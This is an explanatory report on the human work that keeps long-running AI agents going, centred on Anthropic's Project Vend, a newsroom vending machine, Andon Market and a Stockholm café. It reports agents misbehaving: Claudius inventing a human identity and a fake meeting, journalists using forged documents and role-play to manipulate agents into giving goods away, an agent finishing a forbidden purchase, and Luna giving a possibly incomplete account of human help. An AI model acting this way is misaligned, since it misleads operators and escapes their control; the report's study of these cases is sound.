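# Human upkeep in long-running AI agent deployments

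## What is human upkeep of an AI agent?

Human upkeep of an AI agent is the work people do to keep the agent running or on task. An AI agent here means a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) that repeatedly chooses actions, carries them out through software tools and receives the results. Since 2025, companies, charities and hobbyists have left such agents to run small shops, manage social media accounts, play video games or work on software projects for weeks or months, and have often presented them as acting on their own. But in most of these deployments, people opened accounts for the agent, restarted crashed software, corrected its plans or carried boxes.

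An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it up, pays for it and can change or stop it. Operators do most of the upkeep, whether or not they report it. An intervention is a single act of upkeep during a run, such as a restart or a message. An unattended run is a period in which nobody does any upkeep.

### How a long-running agent works

A large language model (LLM) by itself takes in text, and often images, and puts out text. It does nothing between requests. To turn it into an agent, engineers write a program around it, called a scaffold or harness, that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and schedule. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

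In each turn of the loop, the scaffold sends the model a prompt describing its situation, its goal and the tools it can use. The model returns text that names a tool and how to use it, such as where to click, what to type or what message to send. The scaffold carries out the instruction and puts the result into a new prompt, and the model picks the next action. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes this loop in the AI Village, a public experiment in which a group of agents, each with its own computer, has pursued assigned goals since April 2025. The server clicks on the location the model specified and sends back a screenshot, and this repeats indefinitely.

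An agent is hard to run without end because everything the model needs to know has to be in the prompt. Each new session "begins with no memory of what came before", as Anthropic put it in a post that VentureBeat quoted. The prompt cannot grow forever, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, a limit engineers call the context window.

A model's performance starts to decline well before its context window is full. Anthropic reports that all models recall information less accurately as the amount of text grows, though some decline more gently than others. One reason is that these models relate every token (a word or piece of a word) to every other, so *n* tokens make *n*² pairs. A thousand tokens make a million pairs, and a hundred thousand make ten billion. Another reason is that models have seen more short texts than long ones in training. Anthropic's engineers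 therefore doubt that bigger windows will solve the problem any time soon.

So the agent keeps notes. In compaction, the scaffold has the model summarise its history when the window is nearly full, then opens a new window that starts from the summary. The agent can also write notes to a file outside the window and read them later. A Claude model playing Pokémon kept maps and running tallies this way across thousands of steps. The Village combines the two methods. After every 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to write down what to keep, and the agent starts a new session with only its notes and recent events in view. When the notes grow too long, the agent has to shorten them.

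Any of these methods can lose information that later matters. Binksmith mentions agents that dropped any mention of their Twitter account from their notes and never posted again. A person has to restore this kind of lost fact unless another agent or a search of the archive does.

The scaffold also contains a good deal of human judgement. *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic's account of its service for hosting long-running agents, observes that scaffolds encode assumptions about what the model cannot do alone. For example, Anthropic's engineers had found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its tasks too early as its context window filled, so they added resets to the scaffold. The later Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this in the same scaffold, so the resets were useless. Work on a scaffold before a run begins is ordinary engineering, and it would be odd to count it as an intervention, but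 it would be reasonable to count changes that people make during the run.

Something also has to start the loop. In a chat, a person does this by typing. An always-on agent usually has a heartbeat, a timer that wakes it at regular intervals without a human prompt. OpenClaw, a widely discussed program for running personal agents, describes its timer on a documentation page titled *Heartbeat*. By default the timer fires every 30 minutes, or every hour with certain kinds of login. Each time, the scaffold sends the model the same standing instructions to follow a short checklist if there is one, leave old tasks from earlier chats alone, and answer with a fixed code for "no reply" if nothing needs attention. The operator can rewrite these instructions, change the interval, switch the timer off or limit it to certain hours of the day. An agent that sends a message while every human is asleep may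 therefore still be following a schedule and instructions that a person chose or left at the default.

### Seven kinds of upkeep

The classification below was developed for this report to compare deployments, and does not follow any published scheme. The examples all concern an imaginary agent that runs a second-hand bookshop.

| Kind | What people do | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Provisioning | Supply the accounts, credentials, computers and money the agent needs | The operator opens a bank account for the shop and gives the agent a payment card. |
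| Restart and repair | Get crashed or stuck software working again | The agent's browser freezes overnight, and an engineer restarts it at breakfast. |
| Steering | Send the agent an instruction during the run to redirect or correct it (a steering message) | The operator writes: "Leave the logo alone and answer the customers." |
| Rescue | Get the agent out of a bad situation, usually by acting in its place | The agent orders 400 copies of one cookbook, and the operator phones the supplier to cancel. |
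| Redesign | Change the model, prompt or tools while the deployment continues | After a poor first month the operator swaps in a newer model. |
| Approval gate | Agree or refuse at a point where the agent cannot act until a person agrees | The agent drafts a newsletter, which goes out only when the operator clicks "approve". |
| Physical labour | Move, fetch, load or inspect things | A student shelves the new stock and takes parcels to the post office. |

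Steering and rescue are easy to confuse. A steering message changes only what the agent reads, and the agent still has to do the work, whereas in a rescue somebody else does it. Redesign produces what is strictly a different agent, so a good second month after a redesign is little evidence about the agent that had the bad first month. Provisioning is easy to forget because it mostly happens before the run starts, but it can be needed again when a payment card expires or a website suspends an account. One visit from an engineer can also include several interventions. For example, she might restart a frozen agent (repair), add a line to its prompt so that it will not freeze again (redesign) and tell it which order to deal with first (steering).

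Restarts may have little to do with the model. In the early version of Anthropic's hosting service, the loop, the record of the session and the agent's workspace all lived in one container, a sealed-off software environment on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost. If it hung, engineers had to "nurse" it back to health. A bug, a network fault and a dead container all looked the same from outside, so someone had to open a command line inside the container to find out which it was. Anthropic's engineers later removed the need for this nursing, without changing the model, by moving the loop and the record out of the container. After that, a crashed loop could resume from the last recorded event, and a dead container appeared to the model as a failed tool call, which it could retry in a new container.

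### Customers and overseers

Many people interact with an agent without doing upkeep, such as a customer who asks the bookshop for a novel or a reader who replies to the agent's post. A rough test is whether the person would have done the same thing if a human had been in charge. People also buy novels from human booksellers, so the customer's request isn't upkeep. Explaining to the agent how to close a pop-up window is upkeep, because people don't usually have to explain that to a human bookseller.

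Upkeep has to be judged act by act, because the same person can do both upkeep and other things. During the AI Village's first months, any viewer could write in the agents' group chat, and some viewers did upkeep there by getting stuck agents moving again. Customers are sometimes in a similar position. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a Claude model ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The customers were Anthropic employees, who could also alert the agent to delays and other problems. Some of these alerts are the kind customers would give any shop, and some may be closer to colleagues helping out.

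Physical labour fits the test badly, because a human bookseller might hire the student too. It belongs in the table because an agent without a body needs people to do physical work, but it is weak evidence of any failing in the model's judgement.

Oversight is hard to separate from upkeep. People oversee an agent to stop it from defrauding, endangering or pestering anyone, and they do upkeep so that it can carry out its task, but the acts often look identical. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), a study of how people use agents, including the company's programming agent Claude Code, treats approvals and interruptions as ways of supervising the agent. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. When the agent stopped on its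 own, 12% of the stops were to request missing credentials or access, and 11% were to request approval. Much of what the study counts as supervision is therefore also upkeep, since correcting an agent is a form of steering and giving it a password is a form of provisioning. A Claude model classified the reasons, and the sessions were interactive programming with a user at the keyboard, so the percentages can't be applied to agents that run a shop or a social media account.

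A single approval can involve both oversight and upkeep. Suppose the bookshop agent asks to spend $600 on a crate of books. The operator is doing oversight when she looks up the seller to make sure the books are not stolen, and upkeep when she checks whether the shop already has three copies of most of them. If she then approves the purchase, the log records one approval and no reason. To count it accurately, a researcher has to enter it under both headings or find out what she was checking for.

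### Three senses of "hidden"

People who write about agents often call the human work behind them hidden, and the word covers three quite different situations.

An operator may conceal the work by knowingly letting readers believe that the agent wrote its best posts when he wrote them himself. This is deception, and establishing it requires evidence of what the operator knew and what he claimed.

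In other cases the operator discloses the human work, but later retellings leave it out. Anthropic's account of Project Vend says that staff of Andon Labs, its partner in the experiment, restocked the shop by hand and acted as its wholesaler. A retelling that says only "an AI ran a shop" omits this work, but readers can still find it in the original account.

Human upkeep may also go unrecorded. If someone notices a frozen screen and restarts the machine without writing it down, the log won't show the intervention, so a log that lists no interventions doesn't establish that none happened. Even where records exist, outsiders may not see all the human work. Anthropic acknowledges that an agent that looks autonomous in the traffic reaching its servers may have a human reviewing its output at a later stage that the company cannot see.

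Scholars described the human work behind automation long before language models existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) used examples from industrial plants and flight decks to argue that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial its human operator may become, and that designers who try to remove the operator leave that person with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) still starts from her argument. In *Ghost Work*, Gray and Suri (2019) studied people paid by the task to step in when apps and AI systems fall short, and found that this labour was "often intentionally hidden". Their "paradox of automation's last mile" is that attempts to eliminate human labour keep creating new tasks for humans. Upkeep of agents differs in that the person stepping in is often the experimenter, who has a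 stake in how the experiment looks.

### Why the difference matters

An agent that works for three months with human repairs has not shown that it would last three months without them, even if the repairs were rare. For example, a hypothetical agent might have a 2% chance each day, independent of other days, of getting into a state that it cannot leave by itself. Over 90 days, its operator should expect to step in about twice (90 × 0.02 = 1.8), but the agent would have only about a 16% chance (0.98^90) of getting through the same period alone.

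For a business, the distinction matters because an agent that needs an engineer on call costs more to run. Anthropic said it ran Project Vend partly because the usefulness of models depends on whether they can work for days or weeks without human intervention. It also raised the more worrying prospect that more intelligent and autonomous systems might have reason to acquire resources without human oversight. Claims that an AI system could persist outside human control depend on whether it can keep running without an operator. It would have to renew its server, restart after a crash and replace a suspended account itself, or get somebody else to do so.

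A deployment with regular upkeep doesn't show whether the agent could have kept working without it. For example, an operator who restarts the agent at the first sign of trouble never finds out whether it would have recovered.

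## What did people do to keep Project Vend's shop running?

People supplied the goods and filled the shelves in both phases of Project Vend, Anthropic's experiment with a Claude-run office shop. They also tried to talk the agents out of some of their worst ideas. In phase one, in spring 2025, a single agent ran the shop for about a month and lost money. In phase two, which Anthropic reported on 18 December 2025, newer models and a few more agents did better.

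### Phase one

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had already written Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a language model manages a vending machine business. A second AI agent does the physical work, such as restocking the machine and collecting the cash. Co-founder Axel Backlund said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, an August 2025 podcast episode, that they had included this second agent with a real shop in mind, where a human would do its work. When Anthropic offered them space in its San Francisco office, they reused almost all of the simulation's code. The first version took about three days, co-founder Lukas Petersson recalled in Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast episode.

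The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, which the staff nicknamed Claudius, was an instance of Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic told Claudius in its prompt that it owned the machine, should make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could hire people from Andon Labs by the hour for physical work and ask them questions for free.

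Claudius chose the products, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, the staff's chat program. It did some of this well. When an Anthropic employee asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. But it was bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also bought a lot of metal cubes, which had become popular in the office, and sold them at a loss.

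Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, acted as the wholesaler. Claudius's email tool could not send real emails, so its orders to a "wholesaler" went to Andon Labs.

It's hard to say how much of a buyer's job Claudius did. It found suppliers on the web, but a buyer also has to open accounts, pay, chase late deliveries and return wrong items. Anthropic doesn't describe who did these things or how often they came up.

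Sources disagree about whether any of Claudius's emails reached the outside world. When Anthropic published its account of phase one on 27 June 2025, Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, wrote that people intercepted and reviewed the emails before they reached anyone outside, which would mean that some were sent. Anthropic's statement is more direct evidence for phase one, but people were certainly reviewing agents' emails by that summer. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025*, which covers seven vending machines at several AI and AI-adjacent companies, reproduces an email in which an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 asked a programme at MIT about licensing algorithms for resale, after a customer pretended to have a million dollars to spend on them. The email failed the review and was not sent.

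Customers also occasionally tried to correct Claudius. One employee asked why it offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed, announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, and was offering them again within days. Anthropic lists learning and memory among the main difficulties of phase one. It is debatable whether the employee's advice counts as upkeep, since a friend might have said the same thing to a human shopkeeper.

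The host of The Cognitive Revolution asked Andon Labs' founders what Claudius would do about restocking if they went on strike. Backlund thought that it "could definitely figure it out", though he spoke as if a strike would be easy to do but they had not tried one. Claudius did try a couple of times to dismiss Andon Labs and find a replacement, once because it found Backlund's short messages unprofessional. In phase one it could not have hired a replacement, because its emails could not reach another company.

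### Phase two

For phase two, the two companies replaced the model, first with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later with Sonnet 4.5, and rewrote its instructions. They also gave Claudius a customer relationship management (CRM) system, a database for tracking customers, suppliers and orders. Claudius's inventory now always showed what it had paid for each item, so that it would be less likely to sell at a loss. It also got a web browser for comparing suppliers, a tool for setting itself reminders, and a tool for creating payment links so that it could collect customers' money before ordering anything.

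According to Anthropic, making Claudius follow a procedure was one of the most effective changes. In phase one, it tended to answer requests with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Staff then prompted it to check both with its research tools before replying. Its prices went up and the waits got longer, but its quotes were more realistic.

Andon Labs also changed how the agent handled conversations. At first, a single agent had to jump between all the Slack threads where people were asking for things, perhaps ten at a time, and Backlund told Latent Space that this made for very bad customer service. In phase two, several branches of Claudius ran in parallel. Each had the context for its own thread, and they shared some memory, so customers still seemed to be talking to one shopkeeper.

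People also added two agents to work with Claudius. Seymour Cash, the "CEO", set Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and ruled on its financial decisions. Clothius designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other merchandise.

Seymour Cash, the shop's CEO agent, was in effect an attempt to have an agent do some of the steering that people would otherwise do. Petersson said that Claudius kept giving things away because its training had made it a helpful assistant, and the founders wanted another agent to restrain it. After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour refused just over a hundred requests for lenient treatment and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have started to make money despite Seymour, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of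 the same blind spots. Seymour's arithmetic was also unreliable. One of its messages gives a target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too little.

Human reminders seem to have worked better. Andon Labs reports that an agent got back on track when an employee or a well-meaning customer reminded it of its profit goal and asked whether its plans were feasible. At one of the seven machines, an agent had declared a "Happy Hour" and was selling everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It sold one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. After someone asked whether this was financially viable, the agent estimated that it owed goods worth about $493,000 against revenue of $40, and wrote to Andon Labs for guidance. It later cancelled the orders. Andon Labs anonymized its examples, so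 it is unclear whether this happened at Anthropic.

### Why the profits do not measure the agent

The shop's money-losing weeks largely disappeared as phase two went on. The model, prompt, tools, procedures and number of agents all changed, and any of these changes could have raised profits, so the improvement doesn't show how much better Claude had become at running a shop.

To find out how much the model contributed, one would need results from at least four versions of the shop:

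- the old model with the old tools and instructions
- the old model with the new tools and instructions
- the new model with the old tools and instructions
- the new model with the new tools and instructions

Project Vend has published results only for the older model with the old setup and the newer model with the new setup. If profits rose by $100 a week between the two, the sales figures would be the same whether the whole gain came from the newer model, from showing Claudius what it had paid for its stock, or from the newer model using that information in a way the older one could not.

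Even the old and new setups as a whole can't be compared cleanly. Anthropic warns that there is "not a completely clean demarcation between phases" because staff kept changing the architecture throughout, so phase two had no single agent whose record one could examine.

Changes outside the software may explain some of the improvement. Anthropic says it helped that customers had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts. Tungsten cubes became much easier to sell at a profit once Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could add the logos itself. The shop also expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to offices in New York and London, and Anthropic's profit chart combines all locations.

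The newer models probably mattered. Backlund said in 2026 that with the latest Sonnet model, Claudius had become better at avoiding prices that were too low, so a strict CEO was less necessary. He had watched the agents closely, but he had not tested this impression by putting the new model into the old shop. Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try the set-ups from both phases, but this was a stress test in a place Anthropic didn't control, which is a poor way to separate the model's effect from that of the other changes.

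In the phase-one prompt, Andon Labs charges Claudius an hourly fee for physical labour, though the published excerpt leaves out the amount. Anthropic doesn't say whether its profit figures subtract this fee or the cost of the time people spent rewriting the prompts. If they leave out either, the shop could show a profit and still cost more to run than it earned. As late as August 2025, Andon Labs wrote that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention from the Andon Labs team".

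### When people stepped in

Anthropic describes several occasions in phase two when people got the agents out of trouble. Some of these people were not on the project's staff.

In one case, a product engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions that the engineer would buy in January. Seymour Cash was enthusiastic and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with either side paying the difference if the market price moved. Another employee then told the agents that this would break the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. Seymour cancelled the plan and apologised. Neither agent had checked whether this unusual contract was legal before getting ready to sign it. Few human shopkeepers would have known about the Act either, so the episode is weak evidence of how the agents compare with a person.

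When an employee reported that people were taking things from the fridge without paying, Claudius proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, though it didn't know who they were. It then offered that employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour. Another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the wage was well below California's minimum. Claudius backed down, saying that the CEO would have had to approve the hire anyway.

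In both cases an ordinary colleague stepped in using only words. By this report's definitions, these were steering messages rather than rescues, because the agents cancelled their own plans. They also depended partly on luck, because the conversations took place on the company's Slack, where people curious about the agents liked to read along. With fewer people reading, the shop might have signed the contract.

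According to Anthropic, the project's staff had to step in to remove an "imposter CEO". Claudius was holding a vote on a name for the new CEO agent, and an employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". Someone else claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for this, then suggested changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius got confused and announced that Mihir himself had been elected CEO. The project's overseers had to take back control and give the job to Seymour Cash, whom they had already chosen for it. Petersson gave a slightly different account on Latent Space, in which a man persuaded Claudius that the vote was about who should be CEO, got his friends to vote for him, and resigned the next day. Both accounts could be true if he resigned because the staff asked him to, but neither mentions this. In Petersson's version, the problem may have ended without the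 staff stepping in.

Staff would sometimes wake up to find that Claudius and Seymour Cash had been writing to each other all night, in capital letters and emojis, about "eternal transcendence". In one message, Seymour celebrated 12 hours and 47 minutes of achievement. The conversations did no harm beyond the money they cost. Petersson attributes them to the agents' contexts filling up with each other's messages and little from outside, so that they drifted back towards the agreeable assistants they had been trained to be. Anthropic eventually curbed the habit with what it calls "more aggressive prompting". Nobody seems to have been watching on those nights, which makes them some of the few stretches in the published record that look like unattended runs.

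A shorter absence caused trouble at one of the seven machines in Andon Labs' safety report. Andon Labs doesn't name the company, but the set-up had a CEO agent and two agents under it, like Project Vend. Customers were asking for refunds, which Andon Labs' staff processed by hand. After counting more than 30 minutes without a response from the staff, the CEO agent declared a "nuclear payment apocalypse" in its reasoning and created many useless notes and tasks. Its reaction was absurd, but its complaint was partly right, because it had to wait for a person to refund the customers.

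### The identity confusion

The strangest episode of phase one ended without a known repair. On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the cartoon *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When Anthropic employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send a series of emails to the company's security team.

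Then Claudius noticed that it was April Fool's Day. It wrote notes about a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place. According to the notes, it learned there that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as a joke. Claudius gave this explanation to some baffled employees and went back to running the shop. Anthropic says it doesn't know what triggered the confusion or how Claudius recovered. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that "it reset itself".

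Humans may still have helped by accident. In Petersson's account, a customer who found the messages unsettling asked Claudius whether this was an April Fool's joke, and Claudius took up the idea. Anthropic's account doesn't mention the question. If Petersson remembers correctly, the question helped Claudius recover after deliberate corrections by Andon Labs and Anthropic employees had failed.

Petersson also guessed at the mechanism, though he said he was no expert. An agent's context influences what it writes next, so while Claudius's context was full of its own claims to be human, it was likely to make more of them. The invented meeting added an explanation of why those claims had been wrong, which made Claudius likely to behave normally from then on. If he was right, the made-up memory had the same effect as a person restarting the agent or editing its notes, which is how such problems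 are usually fixed.

Claudius recovered from a serious confusion once, after more than 36 hours by Petersson's estimate, on a date it happened to be able to use as an excuse. This is weak evidence that agents can recover without help, but the overnight conversations provide even less, because staff changed the prompts and we don't know whether the agents would have stopped by themselves.

### Why Claudius could not pay

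Claudius could find a product, compare suppliers and decide to buy, but it could not pay. In phase two, Anthropic gave it a web browser but still no payment interface, so that it would always have to check with a human before making a purchase.

Backlund said in August 2025 that customers' payments appeared in Claudius's bank account, which was only an entry in Andon Labs' database. When Claudius wanted to make a big purchase, someone at Andon Labs always reviewed it. Backlund called this review "very lenient" and said they let Claudius buy most things, unless a customer had tricked it into buying something like a 10-inch titanium cube for $6,000.

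The founders thought an agent could probably manage a checkout page alone. Backlund said an Amazon order would be simple, though the agent might need extra tools for steps such as two-factor authentication, where a website sends a code to the owner's phone. Petersson added that it would be slow. They planned to give agents a spending limit eventually and see what happened, but wanted to wait for better models. Claudius therefore lacked a payment interface because of a decision about what it was allowed to do, so the lack isn't evidence that it couldn't have bought things.

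They had some reason to wait. Petersson described an agent that tried to buy five items at about $500 each when it had about $1,600. The software rejected the order because the balance was too low, so the agent bought three and was left with about $100. Petersson doesn't mention anyone advising against the smaller purchase.

By 2026 they had relaxed the restriction. Backlund told Latent Space that the agents could now buy things on Amazon using a web browser. Once, Seymour Cash ordered Claudius not to make a purchase, but Claudius had already started the checkout and completed it before reading the message. Backlund doesn't say whether a human still has to confirm such orders.

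### How much support, and from whom

In its December 2025 report, Anthropic concluded that Claudius, Clothius and Seymour Cash "still needed a great deal of human support". People did physical work, such as delivering items and stacking shelves, and got the agents out of awkward situations with customers. Some of these people appear only in the acknowledgements, where Anthropic thanks Andon Labs for building the hardware and software and keeping the shelves stocked, Keir Bradwell and Allison Lattanzio for stocking the shops in their own offices, and two others for sales advice.

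Some retellings leave out this human work. Fortune (2026) described the premise as letting an agent run a business "entirely on its own, with no human input", which does not match the shop in Anthropic's office but is close to what the founders eventually want. Petersson said they want to automate every part of an organisation, and that the parts that don't work show how far off this is.

The table sorts the published human work into the seven kinds of upkeep.

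| Kind | Phase one | Phase two | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisioning | Starting money, fridge, checkout, Slack access and an account for customers' payments | Machines in more locations, a laser etching machine | Anthropic, Anthropic, Latent Space |
| Restart and repair | Backlund recalls that the agent was hard to restart | No incident described | Latent Space |
| Steering | An employee argues against the staff discount, and others tell Claudius that it is not human | Colleagues object to the onion contract and the job offer | Anthropic, Anthropic |
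| Rescue | No incident described | Project overseers take the CEO role back from Mihir | Anthropic |
| Redesign | No change described during the month | New models, prompts, tools, procedures and agents, and parallel branches of Claudius | Anthropic, Latent Space |
| Approval gate | Emails go no further than Andon Labs | Claudius has to check with a human before buying | Anthropic, Anthropic, The Cognitive Revolution |
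| Physical labour | Andon Labs restocks the shop | Andon Labs restocks, as do two people in their own offices | Anthropic, Anthropic |

People may have done upkeep that no account describes, since the published stories are mostly the funny ones. Backlund complained that code his team had reused from the simulation made the agent hard to restart, which suggests that they had to restart it, but neither he nor Anthropic says how often. Anthropic also mentions that Claudius for a time told customers to send payments to an account it had made up, but doesn't say who noticed or whether someone had to correct the agent.

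Neither company has published the hours people worked on the project, a count of their interventions, a list of the purchases and emails that reviewers turned down, or a dated record of prompt changes. Without these, it's impossible to say whether the agents needed less help in phase two than in phase one, or just different help.

Much of this human work could probably still be reconstructed. The agents and customers talk on Slack, which keeps the messages, and Andon Labs wrote in August 2025 that its staff were monitoring almost every customer interaction by hand. They also exported the agents' histories from time to time and had another model search them for misbehaviour. A similar search could look for times when a person stepped in. If Andon Labs did charge Claudius by the hour for restocking, its database should at least contain the hours of physical labour.

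## What did people do in the AI-run shops outside Anthropic's offices?

In the AI-run shops outside Anthropic's offices, people stocked shelves, served customers, and sometimes corrected the agents in charge. Journalists have described three of these businesses in some detail. One was a vending machine in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom in late 2025. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened the other two, a San Francisco shop called Andon Market and a café in Stockholm.

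### The newsroom vending machine

By late 2025, Anthropic's employees were playing fewer tricks on Claudius. Anthropic still wanted to know how the agent would cope with people trying to fool it, so the company invited the *Journal*'s reporters to try. Joanna Stern, who looked after the machine there, described the next three weeks in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished.

The machine was a cabinet with a touch-screen and a fridge bolted to its side. It had no locks or sensors, so a person had to tell Claudius what was inside. Stern received the deliveries, loaded the shelves and logged the stock. Andon Labs did the rest of the setup.

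Claudius first ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model from phase one, and followed its rules while only a few people were talking to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One of them, Katherine Long, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It then announced a day of free goods. Her colleague Rob Barry accused it of breaking a fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods. It cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine, and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red. The newspaper's staff sent the PlayStation back.

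After a week the newsroom got the phase-two version, with a newer model and Seymour Cash as CEO. Seymour ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius refused discounts. Long came back with a forged document stating that the business existed to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the *Journal*'s staff, and forged board minutes suspending Seymour's powers. Seymour talked it over with Claudius and gave in, and everything was free again. Eventually Andon Labs shut the machine down.

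Stern doesn't mention anyone from Anthropic or Andon Labs stepping in to stop the giveaways. Order returned only once, when the second version replaced the first in a redesign that the companies may have planned anyway. Colleagues in Anthropic's own office had warned the agents about an illegal onion contract, whereas colleagues in the newsroom forged the documents. The three weeks therefore give some idea of how Claudius did without rescue, but under unusual conditions, because 70 customers were working together to ruin the shop.

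The two companies suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals as its context window filled up. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that ran the test, also said this model had fewer safeguards than the ones Anthropic's customers use. If they are right, changes to the software could prevent some of these failures without anyone having to watch the chat.

### Andon Market

By the spring of 2026, Andon Labs considered vending machines "too easy" for the best models, according to the launch post quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit.

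Luna had much more to decide than Claudius. It designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). It also found painters online, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review, according to *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, bzh.life's Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. Some of its decisions were questionable. SUCCESS reported that it paid the women $2 an hour less than a man it hired. It also ordered too many kinds of scented candle.

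People did the work that required a legal person or a body. Andon Labs signed the lease and obtained the permits. It formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, and when Luna, the AI running the shop, cancels a shift, people at the company sort out the wages. Luna at first scheduled too few workers for the weekend rush, and the rota changed after a discussion with the team. Reporters who visited for Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) saw attendants greet customers and restock the shelves.

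Thirteen days after the opening, someone on the forum Hacker News asked for logs separating human decisions from Luna's. Luna gave examples instead of logs in its reply, published in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*. It wrote that no human had approved its orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, its deals with artists or its changes to the staff schedule. But when a checkout tool broke, it had to report the fault to "the Board", which seems to mean Andon Labs' staff. It also went to the Board for new features and some physical tasks.

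Luna's reply is a useful list of what it could not do, but it is weak evidence of how little people did, because Luna was answering sceptics and an agent can't report work that people do without telling it. Claudius, for example, never knew that its wholesaler was Andon Labs.

### The employee who was always late

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee. Several outlets reported this as the first time an AI had fired a human, but the details make it look more like a joint decision.

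Luna wrote a staff handbook before hiring anyone. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and further ones to dismissal, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder. One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts and once opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded six of the 17 late arrivals. Stan reports that Luna had issued warnings and arranged extra training, but had lost track of the handbook.

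After some months, Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance from the company, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*. The company's staff checked the legal and ethical issues and carried out the dismissal themselves. Luna had advised doing so in a conversation, which meant a person had to do it.

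Andon Labs acknowledged its part, writing that Luna "needed a nudge from us" (quoted in Pirate Wires, *the first human fired by ai*, 2026). Barmann (2026) wrote in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that it felt as though the humans had led Luna to the decision. That seems fair, since an employer who asks a manager to reread the rules on lateness and reconsider one particular worker is asking a leading question.

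The months before the nudge are more informative about what Luna does alone. Nobody reminded it of the handbook then, and it put up with the lateness. Co-founder Lukas Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner. A better memory, or even a scaffold that put the handbook into every prompt, might well have been enough to fix this. It's less clear that either would have helped afterwards, when Luna was quick to recommend a replacement who had missed the first interview and may have been underqualified.

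It is also unclear which model had forgotten the handbook. Stan names Claude Sonnet 4.6, and TechFeed names Claude Opus 4.8. Both could be right if Andon Labs changed the model during the summer. Co-founder Axel Backlund had told Observer that the company would try new models as they came out (*Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026).

### The café in Stockholm

The café's manager is an agent called Mona, which at first ran on Google's Gemini. Andon Labs signed the lease and gave Mona a budget of about $21,000, according to Lukas Petersson in *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*. Mona set the menu prices, hired the staff, kept the accounts and applied for food permits (Business Today, 2026). It also arranged electricity and internet, got permission for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers, according to Landymore (2026)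 in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. A person might have had to do these tasks for Claudius.

Mona was worse at the daily ordering. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a café with a handful of staff. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed these mistakes to Mona forgetting earlier orders once they dropped out of its context window.

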